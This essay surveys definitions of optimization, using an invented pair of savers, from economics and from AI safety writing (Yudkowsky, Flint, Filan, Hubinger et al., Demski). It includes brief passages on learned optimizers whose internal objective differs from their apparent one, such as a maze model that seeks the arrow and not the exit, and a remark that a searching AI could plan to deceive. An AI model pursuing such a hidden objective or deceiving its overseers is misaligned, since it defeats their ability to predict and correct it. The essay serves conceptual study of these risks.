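# What an optimizer is, and whether people maximise the objectives they state

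## Objectives, options and drives

In mathematics, optimization means choosing, from a set of alternatives, the one that scores highest on a given function. William Brock and Steven Durlauf start from that definition in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizing Behavior*, then describe the economic model in which people choose the actions that are best by their own preferences, given their constraints and what they believe each action will bring about. In an introductory economics course, for example, a consumer buys the bundle of goods that gives her the most satisfaction within her budget. Other social scientists dispute the model. Sociologists stress how social structures shape what people want and believe, and psychologists point to errors, limits on how much information people can process, and preferences that contradict one another.

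Researchers on AI safety apply the word more widely, asking whether evolution, a training procedure, the neural network it produces, or a person is an optimizer. The question matters to them because much of the danger they see in powerful AI comes from its capacity to push the world strongly in some direction. The research group Dovetail writes in *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and that people tend to feel they know one when they see one.

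Whether people maximise what they say they want is therefore partly a dispute about the meaning of a word and partly a dispute about how people behave, and experiments can help to decide the second. A small invented example helps to keep the two separate.

### Mara and Jon

Mara and Jon both say that they want to save as much as possible this year. Four plans are open to each of them.

| Plan | Saved by the end of the year |
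|---|---|
| Strict budget | 6,000 if kept, otherwise 500 |
| Automatic transfer to a savings account | 3,000 |
| Monthly reminder | 1,500 |
| No change | 1,000 |

Mara and Jon would each have a 20% chance of keeping to a strict budget, and a failed budget would leave them with less than doing nothing would. Mara sets up the transfer, while Jon changes nothing.

An *objective* is what a system's results are scored by, written as a function that gives each outcome a number. Here the number is the amount saved. A *stated objective* is one that a person declares or explicitly receives from someone else, whether or not it governs what the person does. Mara and Jon share theirs. The *option set* holds the alternatives that a choice has to beat, or at least equal, in order to count as best. Write $f$ for the objective and $X$ for the option set. Someone who chooses $x$ from $X$ *maximises* $f$ over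 $X$ when

$$f(x) \ge f(y) \quad \text{for every } y \in X.$$

No plan in the set scores higher than the chosen one. If several plans tie for the highest score, choosing any of them satisfies the formula. The formula puts no condition on how the person arrived at $x$, so someone who picked the best plan at random would also satisfy it.

If $X$ includes "keep the strict budget all year", which scores 6,000, then neither Mara, with 3,000, nor Jon, with less, maximises. But they can't simply choose to keep the budget, only to start it. An *executable option* is one the agent could carry through, given its knowledge, time, computing power and self-control. Starting the budget is executable and saves 1,600 on average. If $X$ contains only executable options and $f$ is average savings, Mara's transfer scores highest, so she maximises and Jon still doesn't. Mara does the same thing in both cases,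 but changing $X$ changes whether she counts as a maximiser.

The idea of counting a person's own limits among the constraints goes back at least to the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which says that part of what economists call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". An animal's top speed limits what it can do, and so does the amount of computing it can manage. Weak self-control fits easily among the psychological limitations Simon had in mind, but counting it as a constraint creates a problem. If Jon can no more face the bank's form than keep a budget, "no change" may be his only executable option, and he then maximises savings by default. Using executable options to judge people therefore requires a way to tell "could not" from "did not", which the formula does not provide.

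Simon also separated the alternatives objectively open to an organism from the smaller set that it considers. Suppose Jon has never heard of automatic transfers or reminders and thinks only of the strict budget and of carrying on as before. Whether he then maximises depends on how he scores a plan with an uncertain result, and Simon set out several rules for this. An agent using the max-min rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The budget can end at 500 and no change ends at 1,000, so Jon was correct by this rule to change nothing. By the rule of highest expected value, he should have tried the budget. This is why Simon distinguished the alternatives, the outcomes they may lead to, and the pay-off attached to each outcome. Writing $f(x)$ for a plan combines all three, which is harmless only once the rule for uncertainty is fixed.

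### A claim with two blanks

*The Logic of Maximizing Behavior and Maximizing in the Marketplace*, a textbook chapter from Saylor Academy, explains that calling people maximisers means that they pick an objective, such as speed for a sprinter, and then seek to maximise its value. This is a fair account of the economist's assumption, but "Jon maximises" can't be tested until someone specifies both his objective, $f$, and his options, $X$.

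If we can fill in a person's objective freely enough, everyone counts as a maximiser. Suppose Jon dislikes bother, and that setting up the transfer is as bad for him as losing 2,500, living with reminders as losing 700, and attempting a budget as losing 1,000. After subtracting these amounts, the transfer is worth 500 to him, the reminder 800, the budget 600 on average, and no change the full 1,000. Jon then counts as a maximiser for making no change, but only because the amounts were made up to fit the choice he had already made.

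*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) treats this manoeuvre as a problem in public life as well as in theory. Any decision can be made optimal by narrowing the feasible options enough and framing the objective to suit, so officials can fit an optimization problem to a decision they have already taken. They can then justify the decision by calling it "optimal" in matters such as university admissions or criminal sentencing, where people disagree about the goal itself. Swapping "maximise" for "minimise" in the same problem also yields an optimal solution, with the opposite effect.

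*Defining optimization* includes the same worry among its hard cases, because one can declare whatever a system does to be its target. Dovetail thinks a good definition has to clear this up, but does not see it as a serious threat to defining optimization. That seems right. The solution is to name $f$ and $X$ before looking at the choice, or at least on independent evidence. "Jon maximises savings over the four plans" is a proper claim, and it is false. "Jon maximises savings net of bother" could be a proper claim too, if his dislike of bother also showed in how he handles his tax return and his phone contract.

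### Preferences and drives

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. It is easy to confuse with an objective such as savings, which also assigns a number to each outcome. Anyone can compute Mara's savings from her bank statement, but her utility function has to rank outcomes as she does, whatever her preferences are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* gives the conditions under which such a function exists for choices under risk. The person must be able to compare any two gambles and must do so without going round in circles (ordering). Roughly, no outcome may be infinitely better than another (the Archimedean condition). And mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, must leave their order unchanged (independence). If all of this holds, there is a function $u$ such that the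 person weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when it has the higher value of

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$. For the strict budget the sum has two terms, $0.8\,u(500) + 0.2\,u(6{,}000)$. Imagine a saver who needs 5,000 for a deposit by December and has no use for a smaller sum. Set $u(6{,}000) = 1$ and everything else to 0. The budget is then worth 0.2 and the other three plans nothing, so this saver ought to gamble on the budget, and Mara's prudent transfer would be a mistake.

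According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, the theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves *as if* it were maximising expected utility. The agent doesn't need to have $u$ in its head, and the axioms don't mention anything it has said about its aims. Jon could satisfy the axioms and save almost nothing, so showing that he fails to maximise savings does not show that he is irrational.

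The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gave two reasons why the act of choosing matters to theories of maximisation, and both apply here. First, people may care about the process, including who does the choosing. Mara may well prefer a transfer she sets up herself to an identical one her employer imposes, but both leave her with 3,000, so a function of the sum saved gives them the same value. Second, people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Jon may never have worked out how much bother a given sum is worth to him, but the year passes anyway and he gets "no change". He ranks no plan above that one, but he doesn't rank it level with or above the others either, because he never made the comparison. This is possible only when preferences are unfinished, since a numerical objective ranks every pair of plans.

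A *drive* is an internal state, such as hunger or the wish for approval, that moves the agent to act when it departs from a preferred level. An agent can have a drive without stating it or making a plan. Mara may have set up the transfer because her sister saves and she wanted her sister's good opinion; once she has told her sister about it, Mara feels better and looks no further. Jon may dread paperwork, and leaving the form alone keeps the dread down. On some theories, behaviour maximises the return of such states to their preferred levels. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the essayist Scott Alexander makes a related distinction between instincts and planning, and considers the idea that the "I" which makes long-term plans is only one module of the mind. "Save as much as possible" would then be a report from the planning module, and the dread of forms would come from elsewhere. He adds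 that the distinction is probably messier in real life.

### Why the definitions disagree about them

If an optimizer is whatever brings about outcomes that rank high on a goal, Mara does fairly well. Of the five possible sums in the example, hers is the second highest and Jon's is the fourth, so she has shown more of what some writers call optimization power.

Other writers look at what happened before the choice. Suppose that Mara copied her sister's arrangement without a thought, while Jon spent an evening comparing all four plans on paper, found the transfer best, and then did nothing about it. Only Jon carried out an *internal search*, which means generating candidates and comparing them by a score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes a similar distinction between internal workings and behavior for learned optimizers, which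 are systems that come out of training and themselves search for what scores high. A learned optimizer's objective depends entirely on its internal workings, and the paper distinguishes it from the system's "behavioral objective", the one it appears to pursue, judging by its conduct.

Another test is whether attributing a goal to someone helps predict what they do. "She wants to save" predicts Mara's behaviour fairly well, but an observer would predict Jon's better from "he wants to be left in peace". By this test he is as goal-directed as she is, but towards a goal he never mentioned. The test has known problems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that without further conditions it counts far too much behaviour as goal-directed, including aimless wandering. If the test is only whether someone chose the best option they could carry out, Mara does better, at least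 if options are judged by savings. Judged by their drives, both may have got what they were after.

### Overlapping labels

The literature does not divide neatly along these lines, and the same word often has several meanings. Joar Skalse, in *Two senses of “optimizer”*, distinguishes a system that solves a computational optimization problem, such as a program that finds the highest or lowest value of a linear function under linear constraints, from a system that optimizes its environment. He counts humans as optimizers in the second sense because they robustly push their surroundings in a certain direction. In the comments on the post, one reader reserves "optimizer" for the problem-solver and uses "agent" for an optimizer that searches over its own actions. Another takes Skalse to be describing the difference between selection, which tries out and scores many candidates, and control, which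 steers along the single path actually taken. A third argues that the distinction fails because every solver runs on a physical machine and so acts on the world. Skalse replies that how far the distinction breaks down has to be examined case by case.

Some writers adjust the definition of an optimizer to include or exclude people, as they prefer. Steven Byrnes, in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, defines an optimizer as an algorithm that uses foresight to search over possible actions, then loosens the definition expressly so that humans qualify. Under the looser version, they may sometimes act for other reasons and have inconsistent goals, as long as they sometimes plan. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) does the opposite. It accepts that people optimize for wealth or status in their behaviour, but denies that optimization determines everything that goes on in them. For example,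 an executive chasing earnings can still stop at a moral boundary, even if she doesn't. The paper denies that AI systems built on optimization have this capacity, which is a much stronger claim than the human example can support.

Even the word "goal" has more than one meaning. *Math for AI safety* describes two current views of agency. In one, a utility function over whole courses of events represents an agent's goals, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility. In the other, a probability distribution $g$ over what the agent will observe represents them. The formula $u(\tau) = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$ translates between the two, where $\tau$ is a course of events and $x_t$ is the observation at time $t$. Mara's wish to save could thus be represented by a utility function that gives large balances a high value, or by a distribution that gives them a high probability. *Comparison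 of terms related to agency*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, lists other criteria people have in mind when they use these words, including whether the system hits a small target in a large space of possibilities, whether an optimization process produced it, and how well it keeps working when its surroundings change.

Goals, executable options and drives are categories for organising the dispute, not three established schools. Questions about goals concern what to write for $f$, and questions about executable options concern what belongs in $X$. Questions about drives concern why the $f$ that fits a person's conduct may differ from the one the person stated. Many positions involve more than one of these categories. Byrnes's description of a human who sometimes plans and sometimes acts for quite different reasons involves all three.

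## Optimizers defined by the outcomes they bring about

Some definitions of optimization depend only on outcomes. They require a ranking of the possible outcomes and a record of which one occurred. Mara's and Jon's bank statements, for example, are enough to show that her year ended better than his. Under these definitions, it makes no difference whether Mara planned, copied her sister or got lucky.

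### Counting bits

Much of this work goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, and his post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank every possible outcome by the agent's preferences, then find the share that ranks at least as high as the one the agent achieved. *Optimization power* is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

$$\text{OP}(o) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome ranked at least as high as } o).$$

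The agent's score rises by one bit each time the share of random tries that would do as well as the agent halves. If only one random try in a million would do as well, the agent scores about 20 bits.

The savings example has four outcomes if we assume the strict budget is kept. We give them equal weight here.

| Saved | Share of outcomes at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (best plan) | 1/4 | 2 |
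| 3,000 (Mara) | 2/4 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 (Jon) | 4/4 | 0 |

One bit is unimpressive, because someone who picked a plan at random would do at least as well as Mara half the time and would score 0.85 bits on average.

Mara's score also depends on what else is on the list. If we add four bad plans, such as lending the money to an unreliable cousin, that each leave less than 1,000, her 3,000 becomes one of the best two outcomes out of eight, which is worth 2 bits. Jon's score rises from 0 bits to 1, although he still does nothing. Stuart Armstrong, who also writes on AI safety, gives a clearer example, which he credits to Tim Tyler. An agent tries to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can, so it prints 0. It scores about 33 bits with a printer limited to ten digits and about 66 with one limited to twenty, though the task is just as easy.

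Counting outcomes is only a stand-in, though, for weighting each outcome by its probability without optimization, which is the measure Yudkowsky wants. Under that measure, a bad plan that is very unlikely to arise by chance adds almost nothing to the score. Suppose that, without optimization, savings stay at 1,000 with probability 0.9 and reach 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 with probabilities 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Mara then scores 4.6 bits and Jon still scores 0.

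It is hard to see where such probabilities could come from. Other savers' results can't supply them, because those savers are making choices too. Armstrong sees a deeper problem, which is that an outcome is a state of the whole world, including whether the agent exists. Mara therefore could not have brought about the outcome "Mara's account holds 3,000 and there is no Mara". Comparing the worlds with and without her requires ignoring some of the differences between them, and the definition doesn't specify which ones.

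Bits also don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. If keeping the strict budget saved 6 million instead of 6,000, every outcome would keep its rank and its bits, but the gamble that Mara wisely avoided would become a very good one. Armstrong uses a similar example to show that averaging the bits of the possible results doesn't give a sensible score for a gamble. Yudkowsky allows a different calculation when the agent's utility function is known, which ranks the plans by expected utility and counts how few do at least as well. If utility is the sum saved, Mara's transfer ranks first, ahead of a budget worth 1,600 on average, so her plan gets 2 bits even though her outcome gets only 1.

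Armstrong had made a simpler complaint in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), that the score reflects how hard a solution is to find and not how good it is. He argued that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but barely better, is nothing to fear. Some readers replied that this mismatch comes from the problem being solved, not from a flaw in the measure. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of a possible 1, another hundred bits of optimisation can't add much value.

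That seems fair, but another comment on the same post is harder to answer, because it shows that bits don't measure difficulty either. Finding the number that brings 17 up to 40 takes only subtraction, while nobody knows an always efficient method for finding the truth values that make a long logical formula true. Yet we can set up both tasks so that a random guess has the same chance of success, and solving either then counts as the same number of bits. Yudkowsky replied to a similar comment that effort is a separate matter, since a problem that is easy for one mind may be too hard for another.

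### From a high score to an optimizer

A high score alone doesn't make something an optimizer. Yudkowsky points out that if a coin always lands heads, we don't need to suppose that it wants to, because "the coin always comes up heads" fully describes what it does. It becomes useful to call something an optimizer when we can predict the final result but not the steps that lead to it, so the criterion depends on what we can predict as well as on outcomes.

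One of his readers found a statistical gap in the argument from improbable results to optimizers. If we know that any optimizer at work would have reached at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. How strongly a result supports an optimizer depends on how much more probable the result is with one than without one. Similarly, one good year of saving proves little about whether a person is maximising their savings until we know how well a determined saver usually does in a year.

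A longer record helps, but it can be ambiguous. If Mara saves 3,000 in each of ten years, random picks from the four plans would match her every time with probability 1 in 1,024, which gives her 10 bits of optimization. But she filled in the form only once. Yudkowsky discusses the same ambiguity in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their optimization once, while the program has to optimize each game separately. Ten good years may therefore be evidence of a strong optimizer or of a single good decision, depending on what one counts as a choice.

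### Systems that recover

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint identifies optimization by a system's recovery from disturbance rather than by the improbability of its outcome. He defines an *optimizing system* as a physically closed system that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way.

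One of his examples is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, beds, power, materials and a blueprint, and given suitable instructions and incentives. If left alone, they will build a house that matches the blueprint. If someone slips in at night and takes down a wall, they will put up another the next day. The basin contains all the arrangements of viable builders and usable materials, and the target set contains the far fewer arrangements in which the materials form that house. Recovery is impossible if the intruder kills the builders or burns the timber.

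Flint finds the same pattern in a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess $x$ and repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the function $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x$ is the answer. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the next steps correct it, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer. Flint accepts that every basin has an edge, but he includes every number the computer can represent in this one, which is too wide for the code he prints. If someone changes the guess to −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two, and if they change it to 100, each step overshoots further than the last.

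Flint defines the whole system, without first separating an optimizer from the thing it optimizes, because a definition that began with that separation would leave out systems like trees. Some systems do divide this way, at least roughly, and he calls the degree to which they do *duality*. In the chamber, for example, it would be natural to call the builders the optimizer and the bricks the thing they optimize. A robot moving a vase also has high duality, but a tree has none, even though it grows towards full size from a seed, a sapling or a stump. Natural selection may explain how trees came to exist, but it isn't a part of the tree that drives its growth. The DNA isn't a separate optimizer either, since it can't do anything without the rest of the cell, and each cell has its own copy. Flint adds that people expect to find a central mind with central intentions because they think they have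 one themselves, and that human minds are less centralized than they seem.

The two definitions can give different results for Mara. If she lost 500 from her savings in May, she might notice and raise the transfer until she was back on course for 3,000. Or she might leave the transfer unchanged and end the year with 2,500. Both versions of Mara save 3,000 in an undisturbed year and score the same number of bits, but only the first belongs to an optimizing system with that target. The second is like the satellite in Flint's example, which stays in its new orbit after a nudge. Jon is like the satellite too, because if his sister set up a transfer for him, he would probably leave it running. So he doesn't even optimize for keeping things as they are.

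### Bottle caps and livers

Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, gave a well-known counterexample to definitions by outcome in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). He argued against the idea that a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective scores much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would, so by this definition it optimizes for keeping the water in. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object that some optimizer designed for that purpose.

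Filan admits that the cap doesn't refute Yudkowsky's full account, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "an optimizer", as with the coin. His second example, his own liver, has no such simple description. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and it could hardly do anything else that would make him much richer. It would still be odd to call the liver an optimizer of his bank balance.

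Flint answers both cases. With an ordinary cap, he takes the basin and the target to be the same set of states, those with the water inside the bottle, so the system doesn't move from a larger set to a smaller one. A reader objected that the basin could just as well include the states with water outside. Flint's other reason is therefore better, which is that a water molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in. The same reader imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets molecules in but not out. All the water would eventually end up in the bottle, and the definition would count the room as an optimizing system. As for the liver, Flint accepts that a person making money and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system. But he thinks asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes is like asking which part of a planet and its star does the orbiting.

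The comparison with a world where the system doesn't exist can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing a system that did bring about the outcome. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a later post by Filan, borrows from a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility in which a person acts on her own decision but couldn't have done otherwise. In a savings version, Mara's bank plans to enrol her in the same transfer if she hasn't set one up by February, but she sets it up in January. Her savings would have been the same without her decision, so she gets no credit under this test, even though she chose the plan and carried it out.

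### Yellow leaves and the choice of target

One of Flint's readers asked whether a drying leaf is an optimizing system, since it turns yellow in the sun from almost any starting state, and asked the same about a knife that goes blunt when nobody sharpens it. The reader worried that the definition would include anything that looks different as it ages.

Flint had answered an earlier version of the question, about leaves that rot and bodies that age, by appealing to entropy. The disordered end states make up most of the possible states, so they aren't a small target. But the same reasoning could rule out one of his own examples, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. As another reader pointed out, the ball's energy ends up as heat, and there are vastly more ways for energy to be spread through the ball and ground as heat than for it to keep the ball moving. The ball has a small target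 only if we describe it by its position and ignore the heat, but the leaf also has a small target if we describe it by its colour.

Whether a system counts as an optimizer can depend on the target chosen. In his essay, Flint says a table of moving billiard balls isn't an optimizing system, because shifting one ball changes the arrangement in which they all come to rest. When a reader proposed "all the balls are still" as the target, Flint agreed that the table then qualifies. Similarly, his satellite doesn't return to its old orbit after a nudge, but a satellite in low orbit reliably ends up as wreckage on the ground. So "this is an optimizing system", like "Jon maximises", is incomplete unless the target is named.

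*Defining optimization* accepts the broad result. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a set of states towards which a system settles. Dovetail counts systems with attractors as optimizers, though often boring ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class. A critical review published with Flint's essay says that agents, unlike the boring cases, learn. An agent can steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. The review argues that ignoring this difference puts pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as dangerous AI, although they need quite different remedies. The ability to learn also separates Mara from the leaf, because she could probably work out how to save if she moved to a country with unfamiliar banks.

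### A solver that doesn't start anywhere

Another objection is that this definition excludes some programs that are optimizers in the textbook sense. A program can find the lowest point of a suitable function by differentiating it, setting the derivative to zero and solving the equation. It doesn't start with a poor answer and improve it, so there is no range of starting states from which it approaches the target.

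Flint replied that one-step methods are rare in practice, because the stable ways of solving such problems usually involve repeated correction. He noted that if a bit flips in the middle of a one-step calculation, the error stays, whereas a self-correcting method would remove it. But he conceded that his definition departs from common usage here, and said he was interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target despite disturbances.

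One reader tried to rescue the definition by treating the previous contents of the computer's output register as the starting state. The program replaces any contents with the right answer, so many starting states lead to the same end state. The original objector answered that this is true of every deterministic program that outputs anything. It seems better to concede that Flint has described something important, but not everything that people call optimization. A person who sees the best option at once and takes it may show none of the gradual approach that he describes.

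### Altair's ordering

In a draft from 2023, Alex Altair tried to keep Yudkowsky's arithmetic while giving up the assumption that there is a mind behind the ranking. He starts with a system whose state changes over time, a probability for each state, and an ordering of the states from worse to better. The ordering needn't be anyone's preference. For space probes that land in a crater and roll down, lower is simply "better". If $p_x$ is the probability of all states ranked at least as high as $x$, the optimization that occurs when the system moves from $x$ to $y$ is

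$$\Omega(y \mid x) = \log_2 \frac{p_x}{p_y}.$$

With four equally likely sums, going from 1,000 to 3,000 scores 1 bit, falling back from 3,000 to 1,500 after a car repair scores −0.58 bits, and no change scores 0. Altair also gives each state an absolute score, $\log_2(1/p_x)$, which is the same as Yudkowsky's measure. This score works for the one-step solver, since it requires only the final answer and a prior probability.

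The leaf still meets Altair's definition. He accepts this because he treats optimization as the weaker notion, which includes balls rolling into basins, and wants to understand it before turning to agents. He also acknowledges that the number of bits depends on whose expectations one measures against. Someone who knows nothing about a rocket might give equal probability to every place it could end up, while someone who knows its fuel and course would rule out most of those places and find its arrival much less surprising.

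### Whose objective?

On any of these accounts, people are optimizers of some outcomes. Altair imagines a detached observer watching a human who is repairing a tractor. The human reads a manual and drives to a shop for an oddly shaped piece of metal. These actions look unremarkable, but some time later a huge quantity of corn grows nearby. The observer could tell from such results that people steer the future in particular directions, even without following the details.

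It is much harder to tell from a result whether someone was pursuing their stated objective. If the four savings plans are ranked by how little bother they cause, using the amounts supposed earlier for Jon, he scores 2 bits for changing nothing and Mara scores 0 for her transfer. The score doesn't determine which ordering is right. Yudkowsky suggests inferring an unknown mind's preferences from some of the evidence and testing them on the rest. That can work, but it requires more than one result, because Jon's single bank statement fits a failed attempt to save as well as a successful attempt to avoid paperwork.

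Flint's builders easily pass his test but raise the same difficulty. The chamber reliably produces a house, but every builder in it may care only about the wages. An intruder who took down walls every night would see the builders put them back up, but wouldn't learn whether they cared about the house. To find out, one would have to stop the wages and see whether anyone kept building.

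## Optimizers defined by a search inside the system

Some definitions of an optimizer depend on how a system decides what to do. The best known comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which defines a system as an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents.

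### Candidates, scores and labels

The search space holds the candidates that the system can generate and compare. When Mara writes down the four savings plans and works out what each would leave in her account, her search space has four candidates. For a program that trains a neural network, the candidates are settings of the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. The search space can be smaller than the option set. If Jon thinks only of the strict budget and of carrying on as before, he searches a space of two. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. That seems sensible, but it leaves unclear how few candidates still count as a search, because almost anyone who hesitates has compared two options.

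The score ranks the candidates, often by the outcomes the system predicts for them. The prediction may be wrong, and the search may miss the best candidate. If Mara miscalculates and picks the monthly reminder, she is still an optimizer by this definition, although she doesn't maximise savings. Someone who draws the transfer out of a hat maximises savings over the executable options but isn't an optimizer.

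It is harder to tell what counts as explicitly representing an objective. On Mara's sheet of paper, the representation might be a column headed "saved by December". In a program, it might be the line of code that defines the score, but labels can mislead. On AXRP, his podcast about AI safety research, Daniel Filan gave Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, the example of a badly written maze program. Its variable "my_utility" favours long paths, but its function "my_maximizer" finds the minimum, so the program returns the shortest path although the names suggest the longest. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of the one the label suggests.

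A stated objective can mislead in the same way. Mara could label her column "saved by December" and still cross out every plan that involves paperwork. The objective of her search would then include avoiding paperwork, even though the label doesn't mention it.

Filan also worried that, because real optimizers often miss the exact optimum, one must either trust the label or call whatever the system achieved its objective. The second choice would erase the difference between an internal objective and one inferred from behaviour. Hubinger replied that the definition applies only to systems with a fairly coherent search and objective, and that many systems have neither. This restriction narrows the problem but does not solve it, because a careless search for the most savings and a careful search for something else can pick the same plan. The 2019 paper acknowledges that no general and precise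 definition of "optimizer" exists.

### Two savers with the same bank statement

Suppose Mara's employer enrols all new staff in the automatic transfer by default. Mara never looks at the alternatives and ends the year with 3,000, the same amount she would have had if she had compared all four plans and chosen the transfer herself. By the 2019 definition, she would have been an optimizer if she had compared the plans, but here she is not. If someone in the personnel office compared several defaults, the search took place there, and its objective may have been to keep administration cheap.

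*Risks from Learned Optimization* makes this distinction in terms of purposes and goals. A system's purpose is what people or training processes optimized it to do, and its goal is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal, because it doesn't optimize for anything.

Even if the savings are the same, where they came from matters when circumstances change. If another bank offers a better account, the Mara who compares plans may move her money, while the default will stay in place until someone changes it.

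Hubinger gave a similar reason in the interview for defining optimizers by their structure. In his example, a model is trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then tested on larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The model may get lost, but if it can still find its way around, it may head for the exit or for the arrow. Models that look for exits and models that look for arrows behave identically in the small mazes, so training rewards both equally. Which one it produces depends on what else the training process favours, such as simplicity. Simplicity is a property of a model's internals, so Hubinger wants a definition that describes those internals.

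Filan objected that training mostly selects for behaviour, and that researchers can see little of what happens inside a neural network, so a behavioural definition might be easier to use. Hubinger agreed on both facts, but argued that behaviour in training can't show how a model will act elsewhere. He is right, but the maze example shows only that internals matter, not that search in particular does. A model with no search, just a fixed habit of turning towards anything green, would also end up at the arrow. The 2019 paper says in a footnote that it assumes search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

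### Annealing and missiles

Abram Demski, who also works on AI safety, wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the paper. He thinks people use "optimizer" for two kinds of process, which he named selection and control, and that the 2019 definition covers only one of them.

His standard case of selection is simulated annealing, a method for finding good solutions to hard problems. The program scores a candidate solution, then tries and scores a changed version, and repeats this many times before it outputs one answer. It can build any candidate in the space, and trying one doesn't change how good the others are. A terrible candidate along the way wastes some time but does no other harm, because only the final output matters.

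Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which steers using sensors and flies along one path. Every turn affects the outcome and limits where the missile can go next. The sensors provide partial information along the way, but by the time the full result is known, it is too late to try another path. *Control vs Selection* compares this with searching for the target using a device that can teleport you to any point in space and back, which would let you inspect as many points as you liked before choosing one.

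Mara selects when she compares four plans on paper in January, and she controls when she cuts her spending in June to get back on course for 3,000. She can reconsider the plans on paper as often as she likes, but she can't repeat the year to try a different one.

The distinction also affects how we count bits of optimization. In simulated annealing, the program contains both the space of candidates and the score, so anyone can compare its output with a randomly chosen candidate. The missile contains no list of alternative paths, so an observer has to decide which paths were possible and how an unguided missile would have flown, and may also have to guess the objective. Armstrong faces the same kind of difficulty in comparing the world with and without Mara.

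### From thermostat to chess program

Demski arranges some examples in a series, to show how much the 2019 definition leaves out.

| System | Responds to feedback | Explicit target | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually | No |
| Plant | Yes | None apparent | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Ordinary thermostats represent a target temperature, but Demski points out that a similar device could have many sensors and many kinds of correction, with no single part representing the target. He sees plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent representation of a target. A guided missile may even track its target with a simple model of the world, but if it calculates its course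 from formulas without comparing alternatives, it has no goal in the 2019 sense. Demski says he isn't sure how real missiles work.

A chess program is a controller, because it has to play each game well and can't take back a move. But it chooses its moves by selection, examining and evaluating many possible continuations. According to Demski, the best-known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Systems in the series first meet the 2019 definition at this point, though he thinks they start to resemble agents somewhat earlier. He also thinks a controller without any search could push hard towards a bad outcome, but not through an explicit plan to deceive anyone.

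A controller with a search inside it can succeed as a selector, by finding options that score high according to its model of the world, and still fail as a controller because those options don't work in the real world. For example, if Mara's figures for the bank's interest rate are out of date, she may compare her options flawlessly but end up with disappointing savings.

Search can also come before control, as when engineers train a robot's controller in a simulator, or when evolution produces an animal. A good search also needs some control. If each candidate takes a lot of computing time to evaluate, the choice of which to try next can't be undone, because the time spent on it can't be recovered.

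### Objects or ways of analysing them

A criterion that separates selectors from controllers is hard to find. Perfect feedback on each candidate, for example, does not distinguish them. Common training methods for neural networks work with imperfect feedback, and a chess program can rarely establish the true value of a move, yet Demski regards both as selection. A thermostat that always read the temperature perfectly would still be a controller.

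The multi-armed bandit problem is a counterexample to another possible account of control, in which earlier choices change how good later ones are. A gambler faces several slot machines whose average payouts she doesn't know. Playing one machine leaves every option as good as it was. But each play wins or loses real money, so she has to weigh learning about an unfamiliar machine against playing the one that has paid best so far. Demski counts this as control because every choice has a cost.

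He prefers a third criterion, which is whether only the end result matters or every result along the way does. This explains why nobody wants to train a neural network from scratch on a live website, where early mistakes reach real users. But it misclassifies evolution, which is clearly selection in his sense even though its failed candidates are real animals that lived and died.

Demski finally considers whether the distinction is between ways of analysing things rather than between the things themselves. An analyst who looks at a selection process from outside, and asks how its single output fares in the world, treats it as a controller with one attempt. An analyst who looks inside a controller for beliefs, goals and plans treats it as something that selects among options. Both analyses suit a chess program. Demski says he is still somewhat confused about the question.

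If Demski is right about this, we can't say whether Mara is a selector or a controller until someone specifies what they want to know about her. The 2019 definition need not depend on the observer in this way, because whether she compared four plans or none is a fact about what happened in January, however one analyses it. It is less clear how much we can infer about her behaviour from this fact. One reader of Demski's post noted that a robot built one way can often imitate a robot built another way, so knowing a system's internal structure may rule out fewer behaviours than one would hope.

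### Solvers and systems that steer

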